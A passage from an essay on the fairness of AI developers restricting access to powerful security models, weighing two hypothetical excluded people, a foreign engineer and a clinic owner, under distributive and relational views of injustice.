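The distinction between acting and failing to act also gives less support to withholding than it may seem to. A developer that gives nobody its model declines to help, while one that vets applicants does something to the people it turns away. The developer also plays a more direct part in those refusals than in an attack on a hospital, because attackers make their own decision to break in. Withholding the model from everyone avoids sorting people, but it also removes the head start for defenders. A developer worried about unfairness would do more good by improving its vetting than by abandoning it.

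### Two excluded people

Suppose a French engineer in California was on holiday throughout the June order and had no plans to use either model. She lost nothing, and because Anthropic shut out everyone, she had no less access than her American colleagues. On a distributive view, she has no complaint.

On a relational view she may have a complaint, since the government classed her as a risk because of her passport. How serious it is depends on what the order expressed. Export controls have separated citizens from foreigners for decades, so an informed observer might see a routine legal category and no judgement about her. The observer might think differently if the government never explained why a trusted employee was more dangerous than any American who could pay for access. Either way, her complaint would be much the same if the order had lasted two days, and the fact that GPT-5.5 was available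 throughout doesn't answer it.

Suppose a woman runs a small clinic that applied to join Glasswing in April. Anthropic politely turned it down because its software had too few users. In May an attacker destroyed the patient records through a flaw in the booking program that the clinic had written for itself. Mythos Preview would have caught the flaw. The clinic closed, and she lost her savings. The criterion that excluded her was impersonal and sensible, and nobody ranked her as inferior. Her complaint is distributive, and it is serious even when judged over her whole life. The substitute that became available in August doesn't reduce it, because she needed one in May.

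Anderson argues that a remedy should match the injustice it addresses, and the engineer and the clinic's owner need different remedies. Free credits wouldn't satisfy the engineer, who wants a better reason or a rule under which her record counts. The clinic's owner already received a courteous explanation, but she needed emergency access or money. A promise to cut future exclusions from twelve months to three would do almost nothing for either of them.
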